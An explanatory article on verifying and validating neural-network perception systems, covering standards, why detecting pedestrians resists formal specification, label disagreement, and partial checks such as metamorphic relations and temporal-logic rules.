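# Verification and validation of AI perception systems whose task cannot be formally specified

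## What verification and validation require, and what a perception system does

A perception system turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" or "tumour in the left lung". The data may be camera images, medical scans or distances measured with laser pulses (lidar). Most such systems now rely on neural networks, which learn their task from examples. Before a manufacturer puts one into a car or a hospital, somebody has to show that it works well enough. Engineers have established methods for this, called verification and validation, but they developed them for systems whose correct behaviour they could write down in advance. Nobody has managed to do that for a task like recognising a pedestrian in an image, so engineers use partial substitutes: statistics on labelled data, simulation, proofs of limited properties, and requirements derived from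 the safety of the whole machine.

### The terms, on a program of a few lines

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users and its setting need. These definitions follow ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, as do those in the *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a standard on AI testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Verification can be done from the written requirements alone, but according to NIST, validation requires knowledge of the use case and of the organisation that will run the system.

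Consider a small conventional program that decides when a car should brake. Its inputs are the car's speed *v*, in metres per second, and the distance *d*, in metres, to an obstacle that stands still. A car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs *v*²/16 metres to stop. For speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, an engineer might therefore write two requirements:

- if *d* is at most *v*²/16 + 2, the output must be "brake";
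- if *d* is more than *v*²/16 + 7, the output must be "do not brake".

Between the two limits, either output is acceptable. These two lines are a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are correct for each input.

Suppose the programmer stores the braking threshold, *v*²/16 + 2, in a table for whole-number speeds only, and the program rounds the measured speed down before looking it up. Every test at a whole-number speed passes. At 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), with the obstacle 13 metres away, the program uses the entry for 13, which is 12.6 metres, and does not brake. The specification requires braking at any distance up to 14.1 metres at that speed, so the program is wrong.

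Anyone who runs such tests needs a way to decide whether an output is right, and any such method is called a test oracle. Here, the tester can put *v* and *d* into the two inequalities with a pocket calculator and compare the result with the program's output. This oracle takes almost no effort to use and works for every input, including those the programmers didn't anticipate.

If the programmer rounds the speed up, a short argument proves that the program meets both requirements. For any speed between *n* − 1 and *n*, the program uses the threshold *n*²/16 + 2, which is never smaller than *v*²/16 + 2, so the first requirement holds. The threshold is too large by less than (2*n* − 1)/16 metres, which is at most 3.7 metres for speeds up to 30, so the second requirement holds too. This argument covers every speed and distance in the range, which no number of test runs could do.

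The corrected program can still fail its users. On a wet road, the same car may slow by only 5 metres per second every second. If it starts to brake from 50 km/h at the program's threshold, it is still moving at about 26 km/h when it reaches the obstacle. The program has met every requirement, but the requirements were wrong for a wet road. Verification cannot find this error because it takes the requirements as given, but validation can if someone thinks to consider rain.

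Ground truth is the state of the world, or a label representing it, against which an output is judged. If a sensor reports *d* as 17 metres when a pedestrian is 13 metres away, the program does not brake, which is correct under its specification. To find the error, somebody has to get the true distance from another source, such as a tape measure or a more accurate sensor.

### What a formal proof takes in and gives out

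The rounding argument was a small example of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of trial runs. Such a proof needs a model of the system, a model of the environment, and a property that the system should have. In the example, the system model consists of the table and the rounding rule, the environment model is the assumption that speeds lie between 0 and 30 metres per second, and the property is the pair of inequalities. Proving that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle would require the environment model to also include the road's friction and an assumed limit on the error in the measured distance.

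A "yes" means that the modelled system has the property in every situation the environment model allows. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete case in which the property fails, such as the earlier example of 13.9 metres per second and 13 metres. Both answers are about the models, so even a rigorous proof that assumes dry asphalt doesn't show that the property holds on wet asphalt.

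The tools that search for such proofs are imperfect. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft international specification on AI testing, defines a verification method as sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does, and as complete if the method reports every property that holds. When a sound but incomplete method reports that a property holds, the result can be trusted, but the method may fail to prove a true property only because of the simplifications that made the calculation feasible. Some of its apparent counterexamples are also artefacts, so they need checking against the real system. Sometimes the tool can neither prove nor disprove the property. NIST judges that formal verification is generally not achievable for large AI models.

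### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. It consists of layers, and each layer of many small units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, … from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant *b*, the bias. In many networks it then applies the ReLU function, which replaces a negative result by zero and leaves a positive one alone:

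output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The first layer takes in the brightness values of the image, and the last produces the answer, such as a score for "pedestrian" and an estimated distance. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function between them, all the layers together would compute only a weighted sum of the brightness values, which is too simple to recognise objects in a photograph.

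The weights come from training. People collect images and label them, for example by drawing a box around each pedestrian. A training program then runs the network on these images, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, repeating this many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The labels are the only statement of the right answer, and they exist only for the collected images.

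Formal verification can use a complete model of the system, since every weight is a number in a file. The environment model and the property are harder to write. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a high-dimensional input, consisting of 1.8 million numbers from 0 to 255, and the number of possible images of that size has more than four million digits. Almost all of them are meaningless noise. The environment model would have to pick out the ones that a camera on a street could produce, and no formula does that. The property would have to specify whether each of these shows a pedestrian.

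### A car that brakes for pedestrians

The braking program becomes part of a perception problem once its distance comes from a camera. Imagine a car with automatic emergency braking, built from these parts:

- a camera behind the windscreen, which takes ten images a second;
- a neural network, the perception component, which turns each image into a statement such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead";
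- a controller, which is the program above and decides whether to brake;
- the vehicle itself, with its brakes, tyres and mass;
- the surroundings, meaning the road, the weather, the light, other traffic and the pedestrian.

The surroundings determine the image, the image determines the network's output, the output determines the braking, and the braking determines where the car will be when the camera takes the next image. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's outputs affect its later inputs. Braking dips the car's nose, which shifts the horizon in the image. It also slows the car's approach to a pedestrian, who therefore appears to grow more slowly from one image to the next. Footage recorded on an earlier drive, however, stays the same whatever the network outputs.

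Because of the loop, the same mistake can be harmless or serious depending on when it happens. At 50 km/h the car covers about 1.4 metres between two images. If the network misses a pedestrian in three successive images at a distance of 40 metres, the misses have no effect, because the controller would not have braked yet anyway. If the same three misses happen just as the car reaches the braking threshold, braking starts about 4 metres late, and on a dry road the car hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. The number of missed images is the same in both cases. False detections can also be dangerous. If the network reports a pedestrian where there is only a shadow, the car brakes needlessly and may be hit from behind.

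The conditions in which the system is meant to work are its operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain. For this car it might be city streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, by day or under street lighting, in rain but not in snow. The operating domain serves the same purpose as "speeds from 0 to 30" did for the small program, but it is much less precise. A proof can use an interval of speeds directly, but "rain" covers countless different images, and somebody has to turn it into data, simulated scenes or a mathematical set before any method can use it.

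The central requirement for the car as a whole is easy to write down. Within the operating domain, its distance to any pedestrian must stay above zero. The rounding argument has verified that the controller meets its specification, but the network between the camera and the controller has no specification, and even a controller without defects will act on the network's mistakes.

### The draft international standard

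ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, is a draft specification that addresses this kind of system directly. It is the third part of a series on testing AI. The draft defines analysis as formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which complement testing but do not include it. Evaluation covers measurements such as error counts by category, checks on whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and monitoring for drift after deployment. The draft does not prescribe a single approach for all AI systems, and an organisation may use any of the three or combine them.

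Under clause 5.1, organisations can tailor the analysis for AI systems that "perform complex perceptual tasks", process high-dimensional inputs and have functions that are "difficult to formally describe". They can tailor it to the system's complexity, the tasks it performs and changes in the deployment environment. The braking car might use one camera network or a more complex chain of several networks with a lidar. Its task might be detecting a person or estimating how far away they are. Its environment changes when electric scooters appear on the streets.

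ISO/IEC give their own driving example of the last of these factors. Developers have tested automated cars among human drivers, and as automated cars become more common, it becomes harder to know beforehand what result a test should have. A change in traffic can therefore make the test oracle less reliable, as well as worsen the system's performance.

The passage permits tailoring but does not require it. ISO's drafting rules use "can" for a possibility, "should" for a recommendation and "shall" for a requirement, so a developer who tailors nothing has not breached clause 5.1. The clause also gives no procedure for using the three factors to choose methods.

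Its legal and editorial standing is also weaker than that of a finished standard. ISO/IEC registered the project in November 2022 as TS 17847 and assigned it to a joint working group of their committees on AI and on software engineering. National standards bodies voted on the first draft between 18 July and 12 September 2025, and the text went back to the committee in October. On 6 February 2026, ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second draft, DTS 42119-3.2, for formal approval. This is stage 50.00 in ISO's codes, the step before a ballot opens. ISO still listed the draft at that stage in June, and in August the American National Standards Institute's shop listed it as the most recent version. None of these entries carries the code 60.00, which marks a document under publication. The wording of clause 5.1 given above dates from July 2025, and the committee may have changed it since. The companion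 volume on testing, ISO/IEC (2025) TS 42119-2, was published in November 2025.

ISO/IEC and NIST disagree about how the basic terms relate. ISO/IEC treats evaluation as one of three branches of analysis, and analysis as part of verification and validation. NIST treats evaluation as the umbrella term, with verification and validation as evaluations that have particular goals, and testing as one of many methods for carrying out an evaluation. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for assembling assessments, NIST again requested comments on how to define all four terms, with a deadline of 6 October 2026. The disagreement over which term includes which does not affect the distinction between meeting requirements and meeting needs. But it does mean that a supplier's claim to have "evaluated" a perception system is not very informative without details of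 what the supplier did.

The ISO/IEC draft also says that formal methods start with a formal specification of how the AI system should behave, yet according to clause 5.1, this behaviour is hard to describe for some systems. The draft's worked example avoids this problem by requiring that a network still output "dog" when a reference image of a dog becomes slightly darker or lighter. An engineer can write that requirement as mathematics without defining a dog, provided that a person has already labelled the reference image.

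## Why correct perception cannot be written down as a rule over pixels

A complete specification for the braking car's network would give the right answer for every image its camera can produce. The dog example in the ISO/IEC draft does not need to do this because it starts from an image that already has a label. Four obstacles stop engineers from writing such a specification: the number of possible images, the lack of a definition of "pedestrian", the limits of labelled examples, and disagreement about the labels.

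### The number of possible images

Each of the 1.8 million values in a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images is

256¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 2¹⁴⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³³⁴⁸³²

Nobody will ever test a neural network that processes camera images on all its possible inputs. A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶, a tiny fraction of the images a camera could produce.

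But a specification doesn't need to list every input. A program that sorts 1.8 million whole numbers between 0 and 255 has exactly as many possible inputs as the camera network, and its specification is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each as often as before, in ascending order. Similarly, a digital circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and the rule for all of them is that the output equals the sum. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, point out that designers of integrated circuits routinely use automated proof techniques.

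Some questions about images are just as easy to specify. "Is the average brightness below 50?" has a definite answer for every one of the 10⁴³³⁴⁸³² images, including the meaningless ones. So the number of possible images doesn't explain why nobody can write the rule for pedestrians, although it does make exhaustive testing impossible and proofs computationally demanding.

### A word without a definition

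A definition of "pedestrian" would need conditions that every pedestrian meets and nothing else does. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, show how attempts to write one fail. Their sufficient condition, which only pedestrians should meet, is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture. This excludes a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind a parked van. Their necessary condition, which all pedestrians should meet, is that the object is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, but most dustbins also meet it. Salay and Czarnecki say that even these two conditions hold only with high likelihood. A mannequin in a shop window would meet the first but is not a pedestrian.

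The list of things to define is also open-ended. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, start such a list with cars, bikes, pedestrians and wheelchairs and ask when it would be complete enough. They have no general answer, since an object that people consider unimportant may matter a great deal for an automated car.

Suppose an engineer accepts the condition about arms and legs anyway and writes it in formal logic. Slightly simplified, it says of an image *x*:

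∃ *l*, *l*′, *t*, *a*, *a*′, *h* in *x*: Leg(*l*) ∧ Leg(*l*′) ∧ Torso(*t*) ∧ Arm(*a*) ∧ Arm(*a*′) ∧ Head(*h*) ∧ Connected(*l*, *l*′, *t*, *a*, *a*′, *h*)

Here ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". The formula is grammatical, but no computer can evaluate it on an image, because nobody has said which groups of pixels count as a leg. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The formula replaces one concept that nobody can specify with four others that nobody can specify either. The braking program didn't have this problem, because the symbols in its specification, *v* and *d*, stood for numbers it received as input.

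If another network decides what a leg is, the specification depends on a second perception component, which has no specification either. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the same difficulty for robots. To state a rule about a gripper "dropping" an object, an engineer may first have to add a perception module that recognises dropping. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a language closer to images, such as a wire-frame figure of the body that a program can try to fit to the pixels. This connects the words to the pixels to some degree, but detectors of this type still learn part of their figure from examples.

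### A perfect definition would be a perfect detector

More generally, a formula that correctly identified pedestrians from pixels would make the network unnecessary. If a formula *P*(*x*) were true for exactly those images that show a pedestrian, the specification would be to output "pedestrian" if and only if *P*(*x*) is true. But a program that computed *P*(*x*) would itself detect pedestrians without error. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019), which proposes using simulators to verify perception, makes this argument. To state that a network has found all pedestrians in an image, one has to know whether there are any and where they are. Anyone who could extract that from the image without mistakes would already have solved the original problem.

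Most specifications avoid this circularity because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of a large number takes a lot of work, but a single multiplication confirms them. A program can likewise check the order of the sorted list in one pass. Pedestrian detection has no such easy check, because confirming that an image contains no pedestrian requires looking for one everywhere in the image, which is the detector's own job.

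The argument shows that writing *P* is at least as hard as recognising pedestrians, so engineers cannot count on having *P* before they build the detector. It doesn't prove that *P* is impossible. A formula that took an hour per image would be too slow for a moving car but still very useful as a test oracle in the laboratory.

*P* could instead be defined by the scene, so that an image shows a pedestrian if it came from a scene with a pedestrian in view. A proof using this definition would need a formula for how the camera turns scenes into images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) states that a camera has no such closed-form description, and replaces the camera with a trained image generator. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a simulator, whose settings specify where the pedestrians are. A proof made either way is about the generator or the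 simulator, not the real camera.

A distant pedestrian and a distant cardboard figure can produce the same image. Any rule over pixels would give both the same label, which would be wrong for one of them.

### Labelled examples in place of a specification

Developers have data instead of a rule. Marko and colleagues want a perception component to detect all the elements that affect control decisions and no others. They describe the training data as an implicit specification of that requirement, and they consider neither the requirement nor the data mathematically precise.

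A set of *N* labelled images specifies the right answer for only those *N* inputs. KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes recorded from a car, has 7,481 labelled training images. A program that stored these images with their labels and answered "no pedestrian" to anything else would meet this specification perfectly, but it would be lethal in traffic because it would miss the pedestrians in new images. Testers keep some labelled images back to expose such failures. Those images also specify the right answer only for themselves, so testers can use them to estimate how often a network fails, but not to determine whether it is right about a particular unlabelled image.

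Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute for a specification. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of inputs, but a training set is necessarily incomplete, and nobody can guarantee that it represents the rest. It may also contain few dangerous situations, because these are rare on the road. They add that training cannot also serve as verification, because it fits the network to the same examples that would be used to check it.

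Salay and Czarnecki also tried to measure how much the lack of a specification limits verification and testing. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, lists 83 methods for developing software. They judged which of its verification and testing methods would still work without a specification, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. The weighted share that remained usable was 50 per cent for verification and 52 per cent for testing. These figures rest on their own judgement of each method and assume that engineers can understand the implementation, which they mostly can't with a neural network.

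*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, argues that a specification for conventional software needs to cover only the code, because people write down the rules. When a program derives its rules from data, the specification also has to cover the data and the learning process, so someone has to check whether the labels are right.

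### When the labels are disputed

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked the labels in ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers reviewed each flagged case, or a sample of the cases for the two largest image and text collections. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3 per cent, which is a minimum because the workers saw only the cases the algorithm had flagged. The rate was 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits and about 10 per cent for quick sketches of everyday things.

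ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels. A majority of workers chose the label an algorithm had suggested in 1,428 of these cases, said both the original and suggested labels applied in 597, and said neither did in 293. There was no majority in the other 598. So for about half of the wrong labels, the workers didn't settle on a single correct one.

For pedestrians there is more specific evidence. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people relabel 1,497 KITTI images that originally contained 896 labelled pedestrians. They split the question "What is a pedestrian?" into two parts and put each to at least 11 people: is this a real human, and what is the person doing? Multiplying the share who answered "real human" by the share who answered "standing, walking or running" gave a probability that the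 object was a pedestrian. The number of pedestrians that the original labels had missed depended heavily on where they drew the line:

| Which objects count | Probability at least 0.5 | Probability at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any height, whole image | 683 | 272 |
| At least 25 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions | 228 | 97 |
| At least 40 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions | 91 | 42 |

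The "don't care" regions are parts of the image where the original annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled. Every number in the table is a defensible count of the missing pedestrians, and the largest is 16 times the smallest. The two questions also in effect define a pedestrian, and that definition is debatable. Salay and Czarnecki count a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, but an annotator using this form would probably have ticked "sitting" for that person.

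*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by much of the same team, covered all object classes in KITTI and three other collections. Relabelling raised the number of objects from 39,597 to 63,348 in KITTI, and from 36,781 to 51,487 in the checked part of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Experts then reviewed a sample of images from each collection. They found that 41.5 per cent of the visible objects were missing from the original KITTI labels and 11.6 per cent were still missing from the new ones.

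Much of the KITTI gap reflects a different convention about which objects to label rather than carelessness, again because of the "don't care" regions. When the team counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.8, the number of missing KITTI objects fell from 22,710 to 961. Wrong names were much rarer than missing boxes, affecting no more than 2.6 per cent of the original labels in any of the four collections. Both kinds of fault distort a failure rate measured against such labels.

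One might expect specialists to agree more than online workers, and on some tasks they do. Researchers usually measure this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two readers agree on 77 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.54.

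*Beyond Cancer Detection*, a study of mammograms taken with a contrast agent, reports that value for five experienced breast radiologists who graded how strongly normal tissue lit up. Their kappa for breast density was 0.68. The five then discussed the cases they disagreed on, and their consensus became the ground truth for training and evaluating the network. Agreement is much higher on more clear-cut findings. Two neuroradiologists who classified possible brain metastases reached 0.963 in *Report-Level Impact of DL Assistance on Teleradiology Quality Support for Brain Metastases*. Three radiologists reached 0.92 on tears and bleeding in the wall of the aorta in *Multi-Stage Cascaded Deep Learning-Based Model for Acute Aortic Syndrome Detection*. So this obstacle is greatest where people have to divide a gradual scale into grades, and small where a lesion is either there or not.

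Agreement can also be misleading. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination once they could see an AI tool's output. Part of that gain may come from better reading and part from radiologists following the same output. Labels made this way would no longer be independent of the tool. In an extreme case, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a study of X-rays of cats and dogs, took the majority opinion of all observers as the truth. Critics objected in a published commentary that the observers included the AI software under test, so its answers helped set the standard they were judged against. They would have preferred surgical findings, pathology or the animals' later health as the standard.

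Some perception tasks have independent evidence of the correct answer. A surgeon can confirm a tumour by removing it, and a surveyor can measure the distance to a pedestrian. For other tasks, the best available record may be the disagreement among experts. In LIDC-IDRI, a collection of 1,018 chest scans described in *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images*, four radiologists marked each scan, saw one another's marks, and could then revise their own. The collection keeps all four results without forcing a consensus. This preserves disagreement that a single label would hide, but a tester who needs a pass or a fail still has to decide how many of the four must agree.

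### Neural networks that do have a specification

Perception would be hard to specify even if the software were hand-written instead of an opaque neural network, because a specification describes what a component should do, whatever is inside it. A pedestrian detector made of ten thousand hand-written rules would face the same images, and the word "pedestrian" would still be undefined. In Salay and Czarnecki's view, developers turned to learning from examples because they couldn't specify perception well enough to program it.

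Some neural networks can be formally specified. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists networks that should compute the maximum of their inputs or sort them. The best-known practical case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe how researchers built a neural-network version of it and proved that it has several safety properties. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the position of another aircraft, and its outputs are commands to its own aircraft. A property might be that if the other aircraft is more than 10 kilometres away and flying away, the network does not order a turn. This property covers infinitely many situations, and its conditions are stated in terms of numbers that the network receives.

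Like the braking program, which is given *v* and *d*, ACAS Xu starts from values that have already been measured. Other equipment has detected the intruder and located it, and the proof doesn't cover whether that equipment was right. The difficulty is in getting from raw sensor data to a human category. Salay and Czarnecki regard "detect obstacles within 10 metres" as something engineers can specify and program with lidar or radar, because it doesn't mention pedestrians. That might be enough for a car that only has to avoid obstacles, but not for one that has to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

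Deep learning does make the problem worse, because a neural network contains little readable logic. An engineer reading a hand-written pedestrian detector can spot bad logic even without a specification because, as Salay and Czarnecki put it, all humans are experts on recognising pedestrians. By their count, 97 per cent of ISO 26262's testing methods but only 26 per cent of its verification methods still apply to a component that has a specification but an unreadable implementation. Camera networks usually lack both a specification and a readable implementation.

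### Human drivers have no specification either

Learner drivers don't have to define "pedestrian", and examiners don't prove that a learner will recognise every pedestrian. If society accepts human drivers based on an eye test and a short drive, it seems unfair to fault a machine for lacking a definition.

The lack of a complete specification doesn't make a perception system unsafe, and requiring one would disqualify every human driver. For many perception tasks, human judgement is the only standard available. Seshia and colleagues think a formal specification may be impossible where a task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human to a human judge.

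A driving test works because the examiner already knows a lot about people. Someone who can read a number plate at 20 metres and has spent eighteen years among other people will also recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat. The examiner can therefore test a few abilities and infer the rest from shared human biology. If a network does well on the same short drive, that is much weaker evidence that it has the other abilities. Marko and colleagues mention experiments in which changing a single pixel was enough to fool a vision algorithm, a failure that examiners don't have to check for in human drivers.

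## Properties that can be stated without defining the object

Nobody can write a formula for "pedestrian", but engineers can state some requirements that every correct pedestrian detector must meet. For instance, a detector that finds a pedestrian in an image should also find one in the mirror image. Such a requirement is a partial specification, so a system can meet it and still be wrong. Salay and Czarnecki define a partial specification as a constraint in a formal language that all pairs of input and output must satisfy. It may allow several outputs for the same input, whereas a complete specification allows exactly one.

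One proposal is that developers of learned components write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements on the data. The specification language need not be conventional, but the specification must cover a large, possibly infinite, set of cases and have a formally defined meaning. A person must be able to understand its limits by examining it, and a program must be able to draw inferences from it. Neither a collection of labelled images nor a second neural network used as a definition meets these conditions.

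### Relations between two images

The mirror rule is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. A tester checks it by running the network on an image and its mirrored copy and comparing the two outputs. The tester doesn't need to know whether the image shows a pedestrian, so this test oracle works on unlabelled footage.

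Salay and Czarnecki define two forms. If *F* is the network and *g* is a change to the image *x*:

- invariance: *F*(*g*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*)
- equivariance: *F*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*F*(*x*)), where *g*′ is the matching change to the output

A network that only answers "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" should be invariant to mirroring. A detector that draws boxes should be equivariant, because its boxes should move to the mirrored positions.

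A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies every invariance relation, because *F*(*g*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) for every image *x* and every change *g*. A car that relied on this network would never brake for a pedestrian. Similarly, a detector that never draws a box satisfies the mirrored-box relation, because an empty list of boxes is still empty after mirroring.

Some invariance relations, taken literally, can be satisfied only by a network that gives every image the same answer. For example, Salay and Czarnecki propose that shifting an image's content one pixel to the right should not change a pedestrian classifier's answer. If each shift fills the empty column on the left with black, an image 1,000 pixels wide is entirely black after 1,000 shifts. Since no shift may change the answer, every image must get the same answer as the black one. The relation therefore needs a limit,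 such as "while the pedestrian is fully in view", and the tester has to know where the pedestrian is to check it.

A relation that holds for one object can be false for another. Mirroring turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign, so a sign classifier should swap left and right in its answer. A mirrored speed limit sign isn't a valid sign, so the tester has no correct answer to compare with.

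Relations that require the output to change are harder to satisfy by accident. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which tests vehicles that pool their lidar data, adds objects to recorded scenes and removes others. The system must detect each added object, must not detect the removed ones, and must keep its other correct detections. A network with constant output fails once the tester adds an object. *TigAug* (2025) alters the position and state of traffic lights in real images and requires the detections to change accordingly. Neither work requires exact equality, because detected boxes shift slightly between runs and an exact comparison would raise many false alarms.

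Other relations concern how the car drives instead of what it detects. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), a car should slow down when the scene changes from day to night. It should also steer the same way when the tester adds other road users to a scene in which it is avoiding an obstacle. The second relation is wrong if a new road user stands where the car is steering.

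### Changes that do not trouble people

Darkening an image shouldn't change whether a system detects a pedestrian, as long as a person could still see the pedestrian. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set such limits by experiment, on the principle that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

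Comparing frost with blur first requires a common scale. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an image-quality measure, provides one. It equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and falls as quality gets worse. The visual change is Δ = 1 − VIF, or zero if the alteration is invisible or improves the image.

About 2,000 online participants then saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose "car" or "not car". The team tested eight alterations: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change. Each alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers. The team sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the value at which people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost this value was 0.84, though people's answers stayed consistent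 with their answers to the originals, whether right or wrong, up to 0.91.

These limits lead to two requirements for a network:

- on images altered within the accuracy limit, it must be at least as accurate as on the originals;
- within the consistency limit, it must keep its original answer at least as often as it does on barely altered images.

Only the accuracy requirement needs labels. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence.

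That result partly reflects the sample size. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent under noise, a drop of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed zero. With a standard deviation this large, a network would have to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, but ResNet50 could gain at most 0.47 points. Other failures were clear. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, one network's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed.

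The limits also apply only to the task, type of image and alteration tested in the experiment. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians in street scenes.

Both requirements compare a network's results on altered images only with its own results on the originals. In a worked example by Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 classifies a third of the images correctly both before and after a change in brightness, which meets the accuracy requirement. The constant network also meets both requirements, since it gives every image the same answer and its accuracy is equally poor on altered images.

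### Consistency from one image to the next

Video makes other checks possible, because real objects rarely vanish, jump or change type within a tenth of a second. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the fatal 2018 Uber accident in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system didn't settle on a single class for her, so the car couldn't predict her path. One of the paper's requirements is that the system classify each new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears.

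Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what holds always, or at some later time. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), a version for perception, can also refer to the detected objects in each video frame. An entry might read: object 1, class "car", probability 0.9, box B1, an example from *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). Hekmatnejad and colleagues extend TQTL with statements about space. One of their formulas, with the notation slightly simplified, is:

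□ ∀*a*@*x*: (◇ ∃*b*: *b* = *a* ∧ τ − *x* ≤ 2 ∧ *P*(*b*) < 0.9 × *P*(*a*)) ⇒ *slow*

Here □ means "always", ∀ "for every", ◇ "at some later time", τ the current time and *P* the detector's confidence. *Slow* means "the frame rate drops below ten images a second during the first second". The formula reads, "Always, for every object *a* detected at a time *x*, if within two seconds the confidence in that same object falls below nine tenths of its value at *x*, then the camera must have been running slowly."

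The team checked the confidence rule on the SqueezeDet detector's output for six KITTI images covering 0.2 seconds. One object broke the rule: SqueezeDet had labelled it a cyclist in the second image with a confidence of only 0.57. SqueezeDet also relabelled a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third image. The team considered the confidence rule too strict because it applies to every object in every image, not only to newly detected ones.

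The spatial statements allow simple sanity checks, such as checking that every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also found mismatches when they applied a formula to KITTI's own labels instead of a detector's output. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) uses TQTL to compare the detectors SqueezeDet and YOLO, and argues that TQTL gives useful information even without labels. That matters on the road because the system has no ground truth there to compare its output with, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*.

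These rules mostly constrain objects that the system has detected. If a detector reports nothing, it satisfies any rule that begins "for every detected object", because there are no objects to check. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects, so their analysis excludes missed pedestrians. A detector that mistakes a dustbin for a pedestrian in every image also passes the consistency rules.

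The checks depend on matching objects from one image to the next. The team numbered the objects by hand, but in a car, tracking software would do this, and its mistakes could hide violations or create false ones. The rule against changing class also has exceptions, such as a cyclist who becomes a pedestrian by getting off and pushing the bicycle.

### Requirements on the data

Salay and Czarnecki want the data to cover the whole range of inputs, with more examples of high-risk situations so that the network makes fewer errors there. They borrow a software testing method that divides the inputs along several characteristics and samples the combinations. For the braking car, four kinds of weather, three of lighting, five distance bands and four postures would give 240 combinations. A program can count the labelled images in each combination and could find, for example, that there are none of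 a crouching person in rain at night. Developers can also compare the data with known statistics. If the heights of pedestrians in the data differ greatly from those in the population, children may be missing.

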